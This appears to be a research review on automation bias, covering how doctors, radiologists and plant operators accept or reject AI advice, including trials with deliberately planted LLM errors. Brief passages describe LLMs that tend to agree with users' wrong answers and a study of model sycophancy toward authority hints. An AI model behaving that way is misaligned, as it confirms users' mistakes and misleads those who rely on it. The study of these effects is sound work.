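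The warning could still be worth having. It prevents about four errors of following wrong advice and causes about seven of rejecting right advice, so it is worthwhile if the first kind of error does at least 1.7 times as much harm as the second. If both are equally harmful, the best level of caution for these operators would be to accept almost all advice, but that would raise accuracy only to about 85.5%. To get much closer to 95%, they would have to become better at spotting wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise distinguishes between losses from following advice too often or too rarely and losses from failing to tell cases apart.

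The published rates allow a rough version of the same calculation for the logic questions. With plain advice, d′ is about 0.26 and c is about −0.28. With Uncertainty Highlighting, d′ is nearly unchanged at 0.36 but c rises to 0.13, which suggests that the highlighting mostly made people warier. With the disclaimer, d′ is about 0.70 and c is −0.20. The higher d′ suggests better judgement, but with roughly 200 answers in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

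A bias towards keeping their own answers can also make people look more discerning than they are. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was not an LLM. Those who saw its advice without explanations kept 72% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same group also rejected 70% of the right advice, so they were mainly reluctant to change their minds. Highlighting the words behind the system's verdict raised acceptance of right advice from 30% to 39% and hardly changed acceptance of wrong advice. This is some evidence of better judgement, though only borderline significant.

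Other interventions also seem to act partly on bias. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but they changed how often people followed the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found in *Does More Advice Help?* that always showing a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. If participants could choose when to ask a peer, over-reliance sometimes fell without an increase in under-reliance.

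How readily people accept advice varies greatly between settings. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with about 1,200 people, mostly laypeople but also some dermatologists and endoscopists. When their first answer conflicted with the AI's, people adopted correct advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. The crowdworkers who received plain LLM advice adopted correct advice in 66% of cases. Neither adoption rate is a safe forecast for pilots or plant operators.

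Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure that doesn't require anyone to judge the advice. A person and the AI decide separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer, whereas both students in Skitka's pairs watched the same aid. In simulations built from the recorded decisions, the procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people the advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It needs a second expert in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, so it might suit X-ray reading but not a decision a pilot has to make in seconds.

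### Does answering first change the result?

Twenty of the 22 papers reviewed by Raees and Papangelis asked people for an answer before showing them the advice. The relative scores depend on this first answer, but asking for it may also reduce the over-reliance they measure. Someone who has already answered has thought about the problem and has a position to defend. Bo and colleagues asked for a first answer partly to make crowdworkers engage with the questions, and they acknowledge that doing so could make people more careful.

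An experiment with professionals supports this concern. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-ray images of dogs and an AI tool that flagged possible findings. One group saw the tool's output together with the image. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output and could then revise it. Radiologists in the second group agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. This looks more like a change in bias, their overall tendency to agree, than in sensitivity, their ability to tell right advice from wrong. They rarely revised their diagnosis, and when they disagreed with the tool, they were less likely than the first group to want a colleague's opinion. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings, so the effect may be smaller where experts already take the most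 care.

Experiments with laypeople have had broadly similar results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement.

But answering first does not reliably prevent over-reliance. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants made a choice and then read why the AI's suggestion was better than that choice. They over-relied about as much as people who received the advice with an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suspect that the direct reply to a participant's own choice was more persuasive. An LLM can produce such replies on request, so a controller who states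 her plan and asks the model to comment might lose some of the benefit of thinking first.

The results of Bo and colleagues are therefore more likely to understate than overstate over-reliance among people who see the advice immediately, though by an unknown amount. The bonus scheme may have had the opposite effect. Both answers could earn a bonus, so an unsure participant could improve her chance of winning at least one by giving two different answers. Some switches may have been hedges that had little to do with trust in the model.

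In real work, operators often give no first answer that can be scored. Agudo and colleagues describe public-sector systems in which the official sees the AI's assessment first and then confirms or changes it. Officials who use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending among prisoners in Catalonia, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. That may reflect deference, especially since only 18% of the prisoners the tool rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. But without the officials' own prior assessments, we can't tell how often the tool changed their minds, and logs from live use have the same limitation.

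A comparison group without the tool, like Skitka's, can show some of the advice's effect even when operators don't give their own answer first. In the plant example, the advice was wrong in 30 cases. Unaided operators would be right in about 20 of them, while operators with the tool were right in eight, a loss of about 12 correct diagnoses. On the 170 cases with right advice, the same comparison shows a gain of 32. The method gives only the net effect on a group, so a supervisor cannot use it to identify which operators over-rely. It also requires two groups of similar skill to work on the same cases, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than on shift.

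Both relative scores also exclude cases where the operator's first answer matches the advice, even if both are wrong, as when an operator suspects the wrong pump and the model agrees with her. An LLM that tends to agree with its users would produce more of these cases and could confirm many mistakes without lowering either score. An investigator should therefore report separately how often the model agreed with an operator's wrong first answer.

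Reliance is even harder to score in a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often go back and forth with an LLM, so no single moment separates their own judgement from the advice. People may also accept one part of an answer and reject another. The researchers suggest tracking how much of the model's output people adopt from turn to turn. The participants in the 400-person experiment read one fixed piece of advice and could not ask questions about it. In a simulator, an investigator could come closer to real use by pausing the exercise to ask the operator for her diagnosis before she first opens the assistant, and again each time she is about to act.

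## Doctors given planted errors in ChatGPT's advice: the Lahore trial

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of LLMs would still follow incorrect advice from one. For their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

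The doctors took part between 20 June and 15 August 2025. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases about fictitious patients, using their normal reference sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from GPT-4o on each case. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to a control group, which was offered the model's recommendations unaltered. The other 22 were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

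The trial's public record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Following an error counts as over-reliance only if the doctor could have done better. But no group diagnosed the same cases without advice, so the researchers could not measure how many doctors would have been right on their own.

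### What the graders scored

For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The trial's advance registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the points:

- one point for each plausible diagnosis
- one point for partly correct supporting findings and two for completely correct ones, and the same for opposing findings
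- one point for a reasonable top diagnosis and two for the best one
- one point for a partly correct next step and two for a completely correct one

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. A grader who knew that a doctor had received wrong advice might have looked harder for mistakes. The blinding was probably imperfect, since a grader who saw the same odd diagnosis in several answers could guess that it came from the planted errors.

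The scheme closely matches one that Goh, Gallo and colleagues developed for an American trial (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Their graders gave no points for a wrong diagnosis but did not penalise sound reasoning about it. If the Lahore graders did the same, a doctor who adopted a planted diagnosis and argued for it well could still have earned a respectable score. The researchers separately reported the accuracy of the top diagnosis, which is a stricter test.

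### The effect on the three flawed cases

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Simple gap | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the two groups received different advice on only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases is twice the overall gap. That is about 28 percentage points on reasoning and 37 on the top diagnosis after adjustment, or 23 and 29 before it. On the unadjusted figures, the treatment group would have scored about 62% on the flawed cases by both measures. If every doctor also finished every case, the errors led to about 19 extra wrong diagnoses in 66 attempts at the flawed cases.

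The doubling is an approximation. The effect on the flawed cases was less than double if doctors who noticed an error also became suspicious of the correct advice and did worse on the other three cases, and more than double if noticing an error made them more careful with every case. Separate results for the flawed and correct cases would settle this. The treatment group's reasoning scores also varied more (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), as one would expect if some answers avoided the errors and others repeated them in full.

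The errors could mislead only the doctors who opened the advice. If 70% did, the effect on those doctors was even larger, at around 40 points on reasoning in a flawed case.

Half of ChatGPT's recommendations to the treatment group on the six cases were wrong, and doctors who were used to a better tool might check it less. Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) tested for this effect over a short run in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*. They gave 38 residents (doctors in specialist training) four correct and four incorrect suggestions. Residents who saw the correct ones first were no more likely to accept the incorrect ones, but four good suggestions are hardly comparable to months of good advice.

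### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error in Rotterdam, and her co-authors Rodman and Shimizu object that doctors are known to diagnose less accurately after receiving wrong information from any source. The drop in accuracy after wrong advice from ChatGPT in the Lahore trial therefore need not involve any special deference to machines.

Zwaan's own group has produced evidence for the known effect. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) gave 19 residents 12 written cases, each with a provisional diagnosis said to come from a colleague. The residents were right in 57% of cases when that diagnosis was correct and 20% when it was wrong. This 37-point gap is as large as the estimate for the top diagnosis in Lahore, although the cases were different and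 the Rotterdam researchers had designed theirs to have a plausible wrong answer.

The residents wore eye-trackers, which give some idea of how wrong suggestions misled them. Residents who accepted a wrong suggestion looked at the findings pointing to the correct diagnosis for 3.9 seconds on average, about as long as residents who had received a correct suggestion. Those who overturned a wrong suggestion looked for 6.3 seconds. Skitka attributed her students' errors mainly to not looking, but the residents who accepted wrong suggestions had looked at the decisive findings without drawing the right conclusion. All the information was on one screen, however, so looking took little effort.

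A wrong suggestion from a person does not always do harm. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022), medical interns read referral letters that gave a correct diagnosis, an incorrect one or none. Average accuracy was 57% with a correct diagnosis, 51% with an incorrect one and 46% with none, but these differences could easily be chance. Interns who received a suggestion of either kind, however, considered fewer alternatives.

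Two more groups in the Lahore trial would have helped to separate the explanations. One would have received the same flawed text under a colleague's name. If those doctors had made as many errors, the AI label would have had no effect. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, made this comparison with 265 physicians who read chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made the physicians much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as AI but relied on it just as much.

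This supports the objection, with two reservations. First, the label may matter in other conditions. A later experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials but gave only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from AI. Second, because changing the label leaves the text unchanged, it can test whether doctors defer to AI as such, but not whether an LLM's polished prose persuades them more than a colleague's hurried note. Testing that would require real notes from colleagues who had made the same mistake.

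### What a group without advice would add

The trial also lacked a group that received no advice. The control doctors had advice without planted errors, so the gap of about 28 points between the groups on a flawed case combines the help that correct advice gives and the harm that wrong advice does, each compared with no advice. The results don't show how much each effect contributes, and that determines how often the tool can be wrong and still raise the average score. If correct advice raises the score by 20 points and wrong advice lowers it by 8, the tool helps on average as long as it is wrong in fewer than 71% of cases. If correct advice raises the score by only 5 points and wrong advice lowers it by 23, the limit is 18%.

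The flawed advice may even have been better than none, since it could still contain useful material, such as sensible next steps or a correct alternative diagnosis. The same group ran a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, with 60 licensed doctors in Pakistan who had also had AI training, 58 of whom finished. Those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6% on diagnostic reasoning, well below the 62% or so that doctors given flawed advice seem to have scored on the flawed cases. The comparison is loose, because the companion trial's cases may have been harder. Doctors who used GPT-4o in that trial scored 71.4%, against 84.9% for those given unaltered advice in the planted-error trial.

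In studies that also tested professionals without AI, wrong AI advice sometimes made them less accurate, but not always. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that professionals doing a dermatology task were 51.0% accurate without AI and 43.9% accurate with misleading AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues in which primary care physicians maintained their accuracy when an AI dermatology tool gave them wrong advice with a convincing explanation. The physicians deferred to the tool more if they saw its answer before forming their own, and the Lahore trial did not require doctors to form their own first.

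### Whether the source matters for safety

For a hospital deciding whether to use the tool, comparing its advice with no advice is more useful than comparing it with a colleague's advice. A patient who receives the wrong treatment is no better off if a colleague's advice would have led to the same mistake. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a 2026 article in which Rodman and Zwaan make a similar argument. They say that bias does not automatically make a model defective, and that evaluators should ask whether doctor and model together reason better than the doctor alone.

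The remedy depends on why doctors accept the errors. If they defer to any suggestion, a habit of reaching their own diagnosis first should help with advice from both colleagues and LLMs. If something about LLM answers makes their errors harder to resist than a colleague's, designers have to change the answers.

Citations may be one such feature. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an LLM's answer with the passages it cited. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 where they judged that no passage supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. The researchers did not control how convincing the passages were, so harder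 questions may account for part of the difference. Still, a doctor who checks a citation may become more confident in a wrong answer, because a passage can be about the disease in question without establishing the diagnosis.

Even if doctors are no more easily misled by an LLM than by each other, a systematic error in a widely used model could reach doctors in many hospitals at once, whereas a colleague's mistake usually affects one patient. A second doctor who consults the same model is a poor safeguard against such an error.

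### Doctors who gained little from good advice

The American trial by Goh and colleagues found the reverse problem, in that good advice did little to improve physicians' diagnoses. In late 2023, they randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose up to six cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have learned them in training. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone scored a median of 92%, 16 points above the conventional group after adjustment (95% interval 2 to 30). The model has long been superseded, but the trial remains a standard example of this problem.

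Under-reliance may explain part of this result, but many of the physicians may never have received the advice that scored 92%, so they had no chance to reject it. The researchers had developed a careful prompt for the model's solo runs, while the physicians wrote their own, and only eight of the 50 used LLMs weekly or more. An investigator would have to read the saved transcripts to tell which physicians saw the correct diagnosis and dismissed it, and which never elicited it. This problem did not arise in the planted-error trial, because the recommendations were prepared in advance.

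The companion trial in Pakistan found a far larger benefit. Doctors with GPT-4o scored 27.5 points higher than those without it after adjustment (22.8 to 32.2) and took about as long per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. These doctors therefore got roughly 70% of the gain they would have got by copying the model, compared with about an eighth in the American trial.

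The training, which the American physicians did not have, may not explain why using an LLM raised scores more in Pakistan. Doctors who used an LLM scored at a similar level in both trials, with a median of 76% in the United States and a mean of 71.4% in Pakistan. The scores of those without one differed far more, at 74% and 42.6% respectively. The Pakistani doctors had much more room to improve, whether because of their experience, their reference sources or the difficulty of the cases. The two trials also used different models.

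LUMS, the university, reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases in the companion trial, so always copying the model would not have been the best policy either. According to Qazi, these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seems to have missed. A doctor who could recognise such cases and otherwise follow the model would outperform both the physicians and the model. This has proved hard to achieve. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came before or after theirs, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

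### What the literacy training can be credited with

The doctors in the planted-error trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after twenty hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because all 44 doctors had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done much worse or just the same. They might even have done better, if learning to prompt an LLM makes doctors more comfortable relying on it. The companion trial has the same limitation, because its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required training for every participant. The university's statement calls training in how to evaluate AI output essential for safe adoption, which may be right, but neither trial tested it.

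Researchers could test whether training changes the effect of flawed advice by also giving flawed and unaltered advice to untrained doctors, then comparing the score gap between the two kinds of advice in the trained and untrained groups. Adding 44 untrained doctors whose scores varied as much as the trained doctors' would give an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap of about 12 points, for example from 26 to 14. Detecting a smaller change with the same probability would take more doctors.

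The content of the training may matter more than its length. Skitka's students followed fewer false instructions after a short explanation of how people over-rely on automated aids. The Lahore course spread its 20 hours over several topics, and learning to write a good prompt would not help a doctor spot an error in a recommendation someone else requested.

The Lahore group has since tested warnings at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups received the errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three LLMs of different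 families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Unlike Skitka's "Verify" prompt, these warnings differed from case to case. The overall score does not show whether the doctors rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or both. Planted errors may also make this kind of warning look more effective than it is. The researchers inserted the errors, so three other LLMs had a good chance of disagreeing with them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green.

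## Radiologists and AI advice: experience, explanations and model accuracy

The Lahore trial could not show whether experience protects doctors from wrong advice, or whether a different kind of explanation would have helped them reject it. Several experiments with radiologists bear on both questions. Some used LLMs, while others used image-analysis software or suggestions that the researchers had made up. Radiologists can usually check an AI system's reading of a scan by looking at the scan themselves.

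### Experience and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the BI-RADS scale, which classifies how suspicious an image looks and guides what happens next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as the output of an AI system but actually simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

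| Readers | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of readers did about equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers judged more than twice as many images correctly as the least experienced, but they still misjudged over half. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

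Nobody in this experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so the table can't show how many errors the advice caused. The most experienced radiologists might have done better on those 12 images simply because they are better at reading mammograms.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions and scores them. On 14 cancers that the tool failed to detect, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. The readers had mostly caught these cancers when working alone, so their omission errors come close to the definition of over-reliance.

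The software also wrongly flagged 14 mammograms without cancer. The share of these that readers correctly passed as normal rose from 21% when they worked alone to 39% with the AI. The radiology news article *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie) describes a case where six of the ten readers raised a false alarm alone but only two did with the AI. The software's marks on that image scored no more than 35 out of 100, and the readers may have found such low scores reassuring. They may also have become less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms.

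Eye-tracking only modestly supports the idea that the readers missed cancers because they stopped looking. When the software missed a cancer, they made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the lost sensitivity to this change. But the fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, as the residents in Rotterdam did with findings that contradicted a colleague's diagnosis. An average over the whole image could also hide a larger change at the site of the cancer.

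### Three ways to present an LLM's diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether radiologists judge an LLM's advice better when it comes with an explanation. They gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few lines about the patient and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis, with no time limit. One group worked without an LLM, and the others received one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4:

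- a plain answer, which named one diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- a chain of thought, which argued step by step towards one diagnosis

The researchers planted no errors and left the model's own mistakes in place.

| Format | Model's own accuracy | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong | Gain over working alone |
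|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% | 5.0 points |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first choice) | 87.7% | 80.0% | 2.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% | 12.2 points |

Only the chain of thought produced a clear gain over working alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Radiologists who saw it rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list of five, but no more often than those who saw the plain answer, which included almost no reasoning. These results only partly support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's errors.

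Another result counts against this conclusion. When the chain of thought reached the right diagnosis through a wrong explanation, the radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the explanation was sound. If they had been checking the steps, the errors should have made them less likely to follow it. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis themselves and paid little attention to the argument.

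The chain-of-thought group also had better advice, since GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when asked to reason in steps than when asked for a plain answer. The group kept its lead when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. Its lead was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. This second check is strict because it removes the cases in which the formats differed most.

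Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did so badly because five named options look like a complete set, so the reader stops thinking of others. That would be a concern for any tool that offers a ranked list of causes, including one for faults in a plant. Length does not explain the result, because the lists averaged 209 words and the chains of thought 189. However, the rates of following wrong advice are based on very few cases. The model was wrong on five cases with the plain answer, seven with the list and four with the chain of thought, and they were not all the same cases. One or two tempting misdiagnoses could account for much of the difference. The radiologists also gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some may have reached the model's wrong answer on their own.

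### Good reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital looked at how persuasive the explanation was. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 patients' chest images, taken from a Korean teaching platform. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, they first worked alone, choosing from a set of possible diagnoses. In a second session, they had help from one of two randomly assigned LLM set-ups.

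In one set-up, GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, the older GPT-4o had to interpret the images itself and was right in 27%. The difference was only partly due to the models. Because a radiologist had already picked out the findings for GPT-5, the 76% does not show how well it would read a scan unaided.

Better explanations made readers more willing to accept advice, whether or not it was right. The odds ratio was 0.79 for rejecting right suggestions and 1.71 for accepting wrong ones. For example, if readers initially rejected 40% of right suggestions and accepted 40% of wrong ones, these ratios would lower the first figure to about 35% and raise the second to about 53%. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in bias towards acceptance, and there was no sign that better explanations improved readers' ability to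 tell right advice from wrong.

Two cases from the study show how the model's advice could help or mislead readers. In the first, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had a cough and breathlessness, and three of five readers chose a wrong diagnosis on their own. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, citing cavities that had grown quickly and a ring-shaped pattern in the lung called the reverse halo sign. All five readers then chose the correct diagnosis. In the second, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The model instead suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, citing a well-defined, brightly enhancing nodule. Its explanation scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

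But the researchers did not assign good and bad explanations at random. An LLM's argument for a wrong diagnosis is probably strongest when the actual disease looks like the one the LLM names, and those cases would mislead a radiologist anyway. Some of the 1.71 may therefore come from the difficulty of the case. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to give readers the same wrong diagnosis with strong and weak arguments.

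Readers also handled advice more successfully when the model expressed high confidence (odds ratio 3.82), but a model's confidence is often an unreliable sign of its accuracy. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) tested LLMs on dental cases that contained misleading hints. When the hint seemed to come from an authority, the models' confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Before using a model's confidence to decide what to check, an operator would need to know how well it tracks accuracy on her own kind of case.

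### When an explanation gives the reader something to check

An explanation can help a reader find an error if it points to evidence she can check. The explanations in both Seoul cases did this, since a reader could look for the fungal infection's ring and the bright nodule on the CT images. But the nodule was really there, so a careful reader could have confirmed every feature in the description and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

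The evidence also has to separate the suggested diagnosis from its rivals. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

**odds after looking = odds before × (chance of the finding under the suggested diagnosis ÷ chance of the finding under the rival)**

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of sarcomas and 65% of fibrous tumours enhance brightly. Seeing a bright mass then multiplies the odds of sarcoma by only about 1.08 (70 ÷ 65). If a ring appears in 50% of patients with the fungal infection and 5% of those with the most likely alternative, seeing it multiplies the odds of the infection by ten, and failing to find it roughly halves them. An LLM can fill a paragraph with findings like the bright mass, which are true and seem to support its conclusion but even together may barely help to identify the right diagnosis.

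A useful explanation therefore names the finding that would count against the advice and shows where to look for it. Checking the advice then takes less effort and is more likely to catch an error. A paragraph that only restates why the answer is plausible takes time to read without making errors easier to catch. The step-by-step reasoning that Spitzer and colleagues tested may have mostly done this, which would explain why it did not expose errors better than a plain answer did. They did not test an explanation written to help readers disprove the diagnosis.

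A heatmap shows the reader where to look by colouring the parts of an image that most influenced the software. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, tested heatmaps on six breast radiologists who read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the radiologists saw the wrong advice first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap and 17.8% with one. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 implies a smaller fall, to about 24%.

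Both figures may make the heatmaps look more helpful than they are. The radiologists read the same mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and a heatmap. By the third reading, they had more practice with the images and with an AI that was often wrong. The artificial errors are another possible reason. The researchers created them by changing the category that the software recommended, so if the heatmaps still came from its original analysis, each map reflected a better judgement than the advice beside it. When software makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis.

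In an earlier study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), a heatmap alone did not improve accuracy. Radiologists found it unintuitive because it mostly highlighted the border of a tumour, while they were used to examining the tumour itself. A heatmap combined with the software's stated certainty raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Pesapane warns in his opinion piece that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises radiologists to treat it as a prompt to look again.

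He also advises them to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, but his group's experiment gives little support for this. When radiologists saw the wrong advice first, they followed it 36.1% of the time. When they read the case first, they abandoned a correct reading only slightly less often, 33.9% of the time. The two figures measure slightly different things, because a radiologist who sees the advice first might have made the same mistake without it.

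### Why experience protects only in part

The other experiments mostly agree with Dratsch and colleagues that experienced readers follow less wrong advice. In Seoul, readers with greater expertise had lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), which would reduce an acceptance rate of 40% to about 26%. In the heatmap experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases without a heatmap and the most experienced in 30.0%, although each group had only two members. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a difference by experience even among trainees. Radiology residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases when the LLM's estimate of cancer risk was right and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell sharply among early-stage residents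 but held steady among advanced ones.

An experienced radiologist is more likely to have an alternative diagnosis in mind when she reads the AI's advice, and to know which finding would distinguish the two. For example, if she knows how a fibrous tumour can look, she can compare that with the model's explanation for diagnosing a sarcoma. A less experienced radiologist may check the same explanation line by line and find nothing wrong with it.

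Experts also rely less on the advice, which can look like better judgement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports a study in which readers of brain scans described the images to an LLM. More experienced readers gave descriptions that made the LLM more accurate, but they gained less from its answers. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a similar result for annotated chest X-rays, where internists and emergency physicians improved significantly with the annotations and radiologists did not. An expert who ignored the AI would avoid being misled by its errors but would gain nothing from its good advice. In the Seoul study, though, expertise roughly doubled the odds that a reader handled the advice well overall, which suggests that experts were doing more than ignoring it.

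Expertise offers this protection only if the radiologist looks for the decisive finding, and software that marks nothing gives her no particular reason to look. That may be why the British readers lost so much sensitivity despite their years of practice. Expertise also helps less when the image is ambiguous. A one-category difference on the BI-RADS scale can be a matter of judgement, and a radiologist who is torn between two categories has good reason to choose the one a usually accurate system suggests. She will sometimes be wrong as a result, but not every such error is over-reliance.

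### Errors far more common than in practice

The software or model in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The simulated AI erred on 12 of 40 mammograms after the practice set, the altered recommendations made up 30% of the total, and the British test set contained 28 software errors in 60 cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, argues that because of the 12-in-40 error rate, the results of that experiment cannot be applied directly to clinical practice.

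The simplest effect of model accuracy is on readers' average accuracy. In the British test set, the software missed 14 of 40 cancers. A loss of 32 percentage points in sensitivity on those cases lowers sensitivity across all 40 by about 11 points. If the software missed one cancer in ten and the readers responded in the same way, the loss would be about 3 points overall, and a gain of 4 points on the other cancers would outweigh it. A similar net gain may occur in real screening. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. The trial also changed how the clinics organised their reading, so the difference cannot be attributed solely to how individual radiologists responded to the AI.

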